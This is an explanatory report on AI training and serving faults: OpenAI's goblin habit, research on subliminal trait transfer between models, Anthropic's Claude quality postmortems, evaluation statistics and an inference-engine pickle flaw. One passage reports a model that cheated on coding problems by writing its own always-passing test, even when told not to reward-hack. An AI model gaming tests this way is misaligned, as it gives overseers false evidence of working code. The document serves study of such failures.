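The result was different when the model already had a habit of mentioning goblins, so it may not count against OpenAI's explanation. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, which brought the rate under the other prompts to 46.4%. They then trained it under the persona prompts as before, and the rate rose to 72.8% under those prompts and 68.0% under the others. OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position, since the company says the goblins may have started before GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose, though, because every training example in the experiment contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward was one influence among many.

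Talk of goblins could also spread when developers reused the model's own answers. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many sample answers, and developers may save some as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the samples, the samples become training examples, and the model that learns from them mentions goblins even more often.

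Copying alone would roughly preserve the habit. If 1% of the samples mention goblins and developers pick training examples from them at random, about 1% of the examples will mention goblins too. The share grows only if something favours those samples. Suppose an answer that mentions a goblin is one and a half times as likely to become an example. The share then rises to about 1.5% after one round, 2.25% after two and more than 7% after five. Each increase is small enough that a developer who compared each model only with the one before might accept it.

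### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Link in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins were concentrated in Nerdy | Counts of responses and mentions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward gave creature answers higher scores | Comparison of answers to the same tasks | Measured |
| The reward caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt | Mentions rose during training | Inferred |
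| The habit spread from Nerdy to other answers | Both rates rose in nearly the same proportion | Inferred |
| Reused answers carried it into GPT-5.5 | Many examples with the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Inferred |

The inferences are good, but something else in the same training runs, such as another reward that slightly favoured whimsical language, could have raised both rates together. The direct test would be an ablation, which means repeating part of the training without the Nerdy reward and counting mentions of goblins again. To test the last link, OpenAI could have fine-tuned two copies of GPT-5.5, one with the creature examples and one without. OpenAI reported neither experiment, and it did not explain why the model mentioned goblins before any reward could favour them.

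### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in one version of GPT-5.4 fell. If Nerdy's former users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, the total should have dropped by about two thirds. But retiring the prompt didn't fix the underlying cause, just as changing the system prompt hadn't fixed the cause of flattery, and the model still mentioned goblins to other users.

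The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes address the cause, but they work only for models that haven't learned the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". A closer search also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

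Waymo could re-rank two rules, but GPT-5.5 had no rule about goblins for OpenAI to change. OpenAI could have restarted the model's training, which would have been excessive for a verbal habit, or trained it further to suppress the habit. Instead, when employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the talk of goblins, the company added an instruction to the prompt.

The programmer Willison (2026) recorded on 28 April that the prompt for Codex had an instruction beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for cases where they are clearly relevant. The instruction was public because OpenAI had posted the code for Codex online, and it appeared in the prompt twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI explained the instruction on 29 April. The company also published a command that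 starts Codex without the goblin lines, for anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free". The command only makes sense if the model still tended to talk about creatures when the instruction was removed.

Instructions like this one can work well enough for a harmless habit, but Zhao and colleagues found that they do not reliably override training. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests, then told it in a system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the same model without the training accepted none. In another experiment, a model learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own test, which always passed. It cheated in 41.8% of answers with no system prompt and 53.6% when the prompt forbade "reward hacking". The model may have been too small to connect that phrase with what it was doing, and a list of named creatures may be easier to follow. An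 instruction also affects only the products that include it, so a developer who used GPT-5.5 outside Codex might have had to write another.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading during training. It adds a penalty whenever the model's answers without a system prompt drift away from those of the original model:

total loss = loss on the new task + difference from the original model without a system prompt

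Training lowers this total, so the model can learn to talk about goblins under one prompt but is penalized for any change in its ordinary answers. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the habit stayed strong under the training prompt. OpenAI could perhaps have kept Nerdy playful this way. But the penalty preserves whatever the original model does, so if that model already talks about goblins, its successor will too.

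### Traits that pass through a filter

OpenAI's choice of filter assumed that the next model would learn the habit from examples containing the listed words. But a word list can miss phrases that show the same habit. Users reported the phrase "Tragic little digital swamp creature", for example, which contains none of the six creatures OpenAI named. A broader filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would catch more such phrases, but it would also remove legitimate mentions of frogs.

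In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a harder problem, subliminal learning, in which a model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. Software discarded anything that was not a correctly formatted list, leaving 10,000 lists. They then trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same model, on those lists, and a control student on lists from a teacher without the prompt.

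The student often named its teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own. When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump instead, one student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. No word filter could have prevented this, because the training data contained only numbers. A statistical test for telling the teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

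Perhaps the trait is hidden in differences too small to see in any one list. A slight excess of one number, for example, is hard to detect in a list of ten but much easier to learn from 10,000 lists. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then drew random numbers with those frequencies and trained students on them. The random lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models.

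### When the effect fails

The effect is less dependable than the Trump result suggests. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, one of their three models, and some students from the other two became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Lists of chess moves also worked less well than numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama-3 students.

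In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to the training method. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

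The title claims too much, because Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while training all the parameters, in a Pythia model with 160 million of them. They also tested whether teacher and student have to be copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that the two must at least start from the same random parameters. Tang and colleagues counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

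| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A trait can pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. For the pairs in the lower rows, the transfer appeared only after a search through many training settings.

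### Whether filtering could remove the goblins

GPT-5.5's training data was full of goblins, which is enough to explain why it talked about them. The research on subliminal learning is relevant to what happens after someone takes them out. If OpenAI saves answers from a model with the habit, drops every answer that mentions a creature and trains a copy of the same model on the rest, the habit could still pass from teacher to student, because transfer is strongest between copies. If the student has a different base model, the danger is probably much smaller, but it may not be zero. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more information than numbers can.

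Another of their experiments resembles a word filter more closely. The student wrote the text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The text never mentioned the animal, but the student could still learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to "bear". Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison cut the transfer sharply, but some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

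The experiments also exaggerate the risk, because researchers deliberately gave each teacher a strong preference, through a prompt or through training, and the students usually had no other data to dilute it. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins in a small share of their answers, and those answers went into a much larger mixture of data. Filtering probably removed most of the habit. Removing the reward was the more important fix, because once the reward is gone, training no longer favours the answers that a filter misses.

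Developers have some options beyond a word filter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a single direction in the teacher's internal activity carried the trait. When researchers removed it while the teacher was writing the data, students picked up almost none of the trait. This requires knowing which trait to look for, as OpenAI did by March. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that works backwards from the data to an approximation of the teacher's prompt, even when students fail to learn the trait. It might reveal a preference nobody suspected, but the goblin habit came from training, and by then there was no prompt to recover.

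The simplest way to check whether the repairs worked is to count how often models trained after them mention goblins, using the same kinds of request as before. OpenAI's published counts end with GPT-5.5, which started training too early for the repairs to affect it.

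## Two periods when Claude's answers got worse

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic had nothing as easy to count as the word "goblin", which OpenAI could use to track its models' odd habit. Each time, Anthropic eventually found three separate causes, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. All six were mistakes in the software and instructions around the models, not changes to the models' parameters.

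### Misrouted requests and stray Thai

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, said this mixture adds complexity because each kind of chip needs its own optimizations.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for requests containing up to a million tokens. On 5 August its routing software began sending ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced load between servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

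Misrouting even a small share of requests can affect many people. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has about a 30% chance that at least one will be. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period also had at least one message misrouted, but their requests were not independent. Once a server had answered someone, it usually got that person's next messages too, so some people had a whole conversation of poor answers while others had none. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had installed the correction everywhere by 18 September.

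The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that picks the next token, and it involved rounding. Claude's models compute each possible next token's probability as a 16-bit number, which keeps only two or three significant digits. TPUs work most naturally with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. XLA, the compiler that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may run some steps at 32 bits because that is faster.

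Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "For breakfast I had" and the two highest-scoring candidates for the next word have nearly equal scores. The 16-bit format can store scores of this size only as multiples of 0.125.

| Token | Score at 32 bits | Score at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| toast | 20.30 | 20.25 |
| porridge | 20.28 | 20.25 |

At 32 bits, "toast" ranks above "porridge", but at 16 bits they tie, and "porridge" may rank first if the software breaks ties by taking whichever token comes earlier in its list. In Anthropic's software, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely ran at different precisions. When their results differed, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

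Engineers noticed this in December 2024 in requests with a "temperature" of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one. They added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the difference in precision and rewrote the token-selection code to remove that difference. The workaround now seemed unnecessary, so they took it out. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates).

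But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate version of an operation called top-k, which finds the highest-scoring tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only near the bottom of that group, but the compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results and lose the top token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

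Losing "toast" does little harm, because "porridge" is just as good. But if the text is "7 × 8 =" and the model gives "56" a probability of 99.9%, losing the top token almost guarantees a wrong answer.

The fault was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's code on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so the company rolled back its code on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

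Engineers then switched to the exact version of top-k, which they found slowed the system less than it once had. They also ran more steps in 32-bit precision. This was a better repair than restoring the workaround, because Claude no longer depended on the faulty operation while the compiler's developers worked on fixing it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 complaints concerned Claude Code and two related products. When Opus 4.6 came out in February, Claude Code ran it at high "reasoning effort" by default, so the model reasoned at length before answering. Some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic changed the default to medium, after its own tests showed that this gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people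 stayed with the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

Anthropic made the second change, on 26 March, to reduce processing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit are still available later. It also caches recent conversations so that the next request takes less processing. After an hour without activity, a conversation would no longer be in the cache, and the system would have to process all of it again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting the old reasoning once.

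Instead, the code deleted it on every later turn. If a programmer resumed a session after a long lunch, each request from then on kept only the latest block of reasoning. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the code on 10 April.

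Six days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Together with other changes to the prompt, this line made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

### Which of the six were specification errors

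| Cause | Period | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Implementation fault |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Implementation fault |
| Missing likeliest token | 25 or 26 August to about 12 September 2025 | Implementation fault in the compiler |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Specification error |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Implementation fault |
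| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Specification error |

The deleted reasoning is the clearest implementation fault, because Anthropic wanted the software to delete reasoning once, but it did so many times. When Anthropic lowered the effort, the software followed its instructions, but the company had misjudged what people wanted. Most would rather wait for a better answer.

In December 2024 the compiler was meeting its specification, because running some steps at higher precision was the expected behaviour of a setting that is on by default. Anthropic's code relied on the false assumption that all the steps used the same precision. The error in approximate top-k, however, was a mistake in the compiler itself.

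Some users suspected that the 2026 changes were really meant to save money. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* quotes one who called latency "a convenient excuse". Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is hard to reconcile with its change to the effort setting, which knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, though Anthropic announced the change in the product and let users switch back.

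### Why the faults looked like random variation

Three hypothetical programmers are using Claude in the first week of April 2026. Ana uses the default settings, never takes a break, and finds Claude slightly worse all week. Ben chose high effort long ago. His mornings are fine, but after lunch Claude keeps forgetting why it changed a file. Carla also uses high effort but starts a new session after every break, and she notices no problem. Ana's problem ends on 7 April and Ben's on 10 April. If the three compared their experiences, they would probably conclude that at least one of them was mistaken.

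An engineer who received all three reports would also have trouble, because the average would show a mild decline with no obvious starting date, even though Ana's and Ben's problems each followed a simple rule. In 2025 the problems differed by model, platform and server. Misrouting affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to what looked like an ordinary load-balancing change.

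The remedy is to split the reports into groups before averaging them. A decade earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google suggested measuring a system's behaviour slice by slice. In Ben's case the useful slice is sessions that have been idle for more than an hour, but somebody has to think of checking it. Anthropic's privacy rules also make slicing harder, because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not sent in as feedback, though this limit is a good one.

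Users can analyze their own records. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings are much better evidence than a feeling that Claude has got worse. The audit could not identify the causes, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

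### What reviews, tests and staff use missed

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them first to a small "canary" group. The evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If one bad token breaks a line of code, Claude may correct the error and still pass the task, even though the mistake would make a user's session slower and more irritating.

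The caching fault in 2026 got through more checks. People and automated tools reviewed the code, and it passed tests of its separate parts and of the whole system. Employees also used Claude Code every day, but many of them were using a different version from the public one. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few automated tests wait that long. An internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. As with the December workaround, unrelated code was hiding a fault. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

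Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the fault when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, though the engineers already knew which change to examine. The postmortem also does not include a count of false alarms, and many of them would make the reviewer less useful.

The tests did detect the loss in quality from lower effort, and Anthropic decided that it was acceptable. A test result also applies only to the setting used in the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. That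 experiment concerned safety, but it is a good reason to test a coding tool at the effort level most customers will use.

### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt and comparing the scores with those for the full prompt. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

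The engineers needed both the broader evaluations and the ablation. If they had removed the line without running the broader evaluations, they would have seen no difference. The evaluations alone would have shown them that coding had got worse, but they could have blamed the new model, which had come out on the same day.

Ablation can produce false alarms. If engineers test 20 harmless lines separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look harmful. Anthropic did not report how many tasks or lines it tested. But the drop appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

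Removing one line at a time can also miss a problem. Suppose a prompt contains "be brief" and "do not explain your steps", and either instruction alone lowers the pass rate from 70% to 67%. If the two together lower it no further, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear harmless. To find the problem, engineers would have to remove both at once, and a 20-line prompt has 190 pairs to test.

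According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which do not appear in the line that Anthropic published. Perhaps Anthropic removed the published line and left an older one with a similar purpose. The user's workaround seemed to improve the answers, but it countered five habits at once, so it is weak evidence of which instruction was to blame.

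### How many tasks it takes to see a three-point drop

Suppose the old version of a coding tool passes 70% of tasks and the new one passes 67%. Engineers want a test with 80% power, meaning that it will detect a drop of this size 80% of the time. They also want it to work at the 5% level, so that if nothing has changed it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. If each version gets its own random sample and attempts each task once, it is

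n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of old + variance of new) ÷ drop²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A task with a 70% chance of success has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the figure for the new version is nearly the same. So

n = 7.84 × 0.42 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700 tasks per version

With 1,000 tasks per version, a drop of three points or more would appear by chance about one time in 14 if the two versions were equally good.

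Much of that luck comes from one version getting harder tasks. Engineers can remove it by running both versions on the same tasks. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted a statistical test from 1947 for such comparisons. The test counts only the "flips", the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 65 go from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass. The pass rate has again fallen by three points. But if the versions were equally good, each flip would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses give 65 or more heads less than one time in 500.

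The saving depends on how many results flip, because the share of flips replaces the two variances in the formula when tasks are paired.

| Design | Variance of the difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 0.42 | About 3,700 per version |
| Same tasks, 21% flip | 0.21 | About 1,800 |
| Same tasks, 10% flip | 0.10 | About 870 |

The middle row matches a rule of thumb from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models and found that pairing usually halves the variance. The last row is typical of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested, but the middle row is probably more realistic for difficult coding tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports running an unchanged model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks and getting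 different results on nine of them.

Repeating each task and averaging the results also helps, because some of the variance comes from chance in the model's answers. Suppose chance accounts for 0.14 of the 0.21. With five attempts per task, that part falls to 0.028, and about 850 tasks are enough. Repetition is useful when good tasks are scarce, but it doesn't save computing time, because it takes more than 4,000 attempts per version, compared with 1,800 for single attempts on 1,800 tasks.

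All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, the correct error bars were three times as wide as those calculated by assuming independence. Coding tasks taken from a few projects may have the same problem. Published comparisons often ignore statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

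### Faults too rare for a benchmark

In its first weeks, the routing fault would have lowered scores by much less than three points. Even if every misrouted request had failed, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would have lowered a 70% pass rate by only 0.56 points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 105,000 tasks per version with independent samples. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would have been 11.2 points on the same assumption, and about 260 tasks would have been enough to detect it. A benchmark of ordinary size could therefore miss the fault for more than three weeks and then detect it easily, if its requests went through the same routing software as users' requests.

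For rare faults like this, a direct check is far more efficient, though someone has to know what to count. No short requests should reach the long-text servers, so a simple counter could have raised an alarm on the first day. Anthropic added a similar check for the corrupted output, which looks for unexpected characters.

Engineers can also compare two setups that should give equally good answers. Kübler and colleagues ran a compressed version of a Llama model in the serving program vLLM, and its score fell from 57% to 18%. The same compressed model did much better in another program, so they suspected a fault in vLLM. Kaplan tested a method that should speed up a model without changing the quality of its answers. During development, comparing answers with and without it exposed two mistakes in his code that would otherwise have looked like real losses of quality.

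Such comparisons cannot require identical text. Kaplan ran the same model on two machines with randomness turned off, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, rerunning a model or moving it to other hardware flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results without making the model worse overall. Engineers therefore have to compare pass rates, which again requires many tasks.

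### What Anthropic promised in 2025 and what failed in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy.

These promises addressed the part of the system that had failed. In 2026 Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected, so the new checks may have been working. But the 2026 faults were in the product built on top. A check that sends test questions to the model doesn't reproduce an hour's break in the middle of a Claude Code session, and it won't use Claude Code's effort level or system prompt unless someone copies those settings. OpenAI's test for overstepping, built around a known incident, was similarly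 too narrow.

Anthropic did less well on the promises that applied to any fault. In both years it had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations initially failed to show the problem. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing in 2025 and 34 days to restore the default effort in 2026. The second delay was partly a matter of judgement, because Anthropic knew what it had changed and tried to make the setting clearer before restoring the default.

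The 2026 promises are more specific. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to its system prompt, with further ablations, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will also run under observation for a "soak period" before wider release, then roll out gradually. If Anthropic keeps these promises, it should catch another length limit. But it made them within days of removing the last one, so the postmortem contains no evidence of how well the new measures work.

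In the postmortem, Anthropic does not promise to tell users about every change to the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without notice. A public list of changes and their dates would have helped Ana and Ben compare their observations, and might have shortened the investigation.

### Why small changes interact

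Ward Cunningham coined the term "technical debt" in 1992 for the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. For example, a programmer saves a day with a quick workaround, which colleagues then spend time maintaining, explaining and avoiding. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems accumulate this debt especially easily because their parts are hard to separate, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

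One of their examples closely resembles the compiler case. A system receives a number that is always slightly wrong, and its model learns to allow for the error. When somebody corrects the number, the model's predictions get worse because it still allows for the old error. The workaround in Anthropic's software played a similar part. The system ran reasonably well with a rounding problem, a workaround and a hidden compiler fault, but got worse when engineers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround.

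Code left over from old experiments causes similar trouble. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of such code. Ten independent on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million, so nobody can test them all. Customers could see the caching fault, but Anthropic employees were running a different combination of settings that made it hard to see.

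Sculley and colleagues also wanted engineers to review changes to configuration as carefully as changes to code. A system prompt is configuration written in English, and it seems to accumulate technical debt too. *PromptDebt* (2025) searched 93,142 Python files for comments in which programmers admitted to a shortcut and found that prompts were the main source of debt specific to language models.

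Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, studied similar comments in 159 open-source projects built around language models. They identified a new category, "Model-Stack Workaround Debt", which made up 6.3% of the comments they classified, but that is only about nine of 143, too few for the exact share to mean much. Programmers eventually removed 49.1% of all such comments, but only 4.2% of the first ones in each file. The software that found the comments was often wrong (166 of 377 in a sample were false alarms), and a programmer may fix a shortcut without deleting the comment. Still, many early workarounds probably stay because later code depends on them.

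As this research recommends, Anthropic found the cause of an old problem, repaired it and removed the workaround after eight months. Leaving the workaround in place permanently would have been worse, because the compiler fault would have stayed hidden until some other change exposed it. But removing a workaround is as risky as adding a feature. Running the new code with and without the workaround first, on every model and at many batch sizes, might have revealed the top-k fault before it affected any customers.

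### What staged rollouts and soak periods can catch

A staged rollout lets engineers compare users of the new and old versions in the same week, so a holiday or a change in the kind of work people bring affects both groups equally. This is much better than comparing this week's complaints with last week's. Adding the length limit to the prompt for only a random half of Opus 4.7's users at first would have separated its effect from that of the new model.

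The comparison needs a measure of quality in ordinary use, which usually has no answer key. Users' ratings are easy to collect, but OpenAI chose a flattering model partly because of them. For a coding tool, engineers could count how often people undo an edit or ask for the same thing twice. The two groups bring different tasks, so engineers can't use paired tests to reduce the number of tasks needed, but a service with millions of users can easily find 3,700 per group.

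A soak period gives slow faults time to appear. To catch the caching fault, it would have had to last more than an hour and include people who left their sessions open and came back. A day of ordinary customer use would probably have been enough if engineers had looked separately at sessions that resumed after a break. An average over all sessions might have hidden the fault. More time does not help if the measurements are too narrow. The length limit, for example, passed several weeks of internal testing, which was effectively a soak period.

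When two changes go out together, engineers can assign them at random and independently, which produces four groups:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old display | 70% | 70% |
| New display | 70% | 67% |

In this invented example, as in the one about ChatGPT's reward signals, each change is harmless alone and only the combination does damage. Comparing the four groups reveals the interaction, but with ten changes there would be 1,024 groups, most of them too small to measure. Companies that make many changes at once have to choose which combinations to check, or make fewer at a time.

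Some faults will pass any reasonable soak period because the change that makes them serious comes later. The routing fault misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days before the load-balancing change multiplied its effect. A three-week soak beginning on 5 August would have ended while the fault was still small. Anthropic would have had a better chance of catching it on 29 August if it had introduced the load-balancing change gradually and watched where the requests went.

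## Faults that crossed companies through copied code and a shared service

The faults behind Claude's worse answers affected one company's customers, but two other faults that became public in November 2025 reached many companies. Security researchers reported that several programs for running AI models handled network messages in the same dangerous way, partly because developers had copied one another's code. A faulty file at the internet company Cloudflare also cut off thousands of websites that relied on the company.

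### Messages that can contain instructions

A large model often runs across several machines. A program called an inference engine loads the model, divides up the work and passes messages between the machines. The sender has to turn its data into bytes, and the receiver has to turn them back into program objects, a step called deserialization.

Python, the main language of AI software, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. It can handle almost any object because a pickled message contains both the data and instructions for rebuilding the object. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, explains that the receiving computer follows those instructions. Anyone who can send the computer a message may therefore be able to make it run their own code. Simpler formats such as JSON contain only data, so a malicious message might include wrong values but not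 commands.

Pickle does no harm if every sender is trustworthy. The engines' developers relied on that domain assumption, which becomes false if somebody connects the machine to the open internet or an intruder takes over another machine on the same network. The engine then decodes the intruder's message just as its developers intended. Tests of speed or accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### How the pattern spread

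In 2024 the security company Oligo found this pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used a messaging library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

The best evidence of copying in Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* comes from SGLang, a popular inference engine. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and vLLM is another engine with the same flaw. Modular borrowed from both engines for its own server. The developers copied the flaw along with the good, fast code they wanted.

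Oligo concludes that the flaws all arose because one project copied another's code, but its report does not trace any copying to Meta's or Nvidia's software. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls the flaw in Meta's software the root cause, though Oligo shows only that it was the first one found. Meta's and Nvidia's developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. The library's maintainers have since added a warning to its documentation, according to Cyber Florida. The warning may stop new programs from misusing the function, but it does not fix programs that already do.

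### What each project did

| Project | Response | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 | Users of earlier versions |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unrepaired and made a new, safe one the default | Users still running the old engine across several machines |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message | Users of versions before 0.18.2 |
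| Modular's Max | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a safer format | Users of versions before 25.6 with one experimental feature on |
| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs by November 2025 | Users of several features, into 2026 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None by November 2025 | Users of this research program |

Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the maintainers decided not to fix it because the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a repair would have required extensive changes. They advised anyone still using the old engine to keep it on a secure network. Both accounts describe the same decision, but the word "fixed" could badly mislead someone who had turned the old engine back on.

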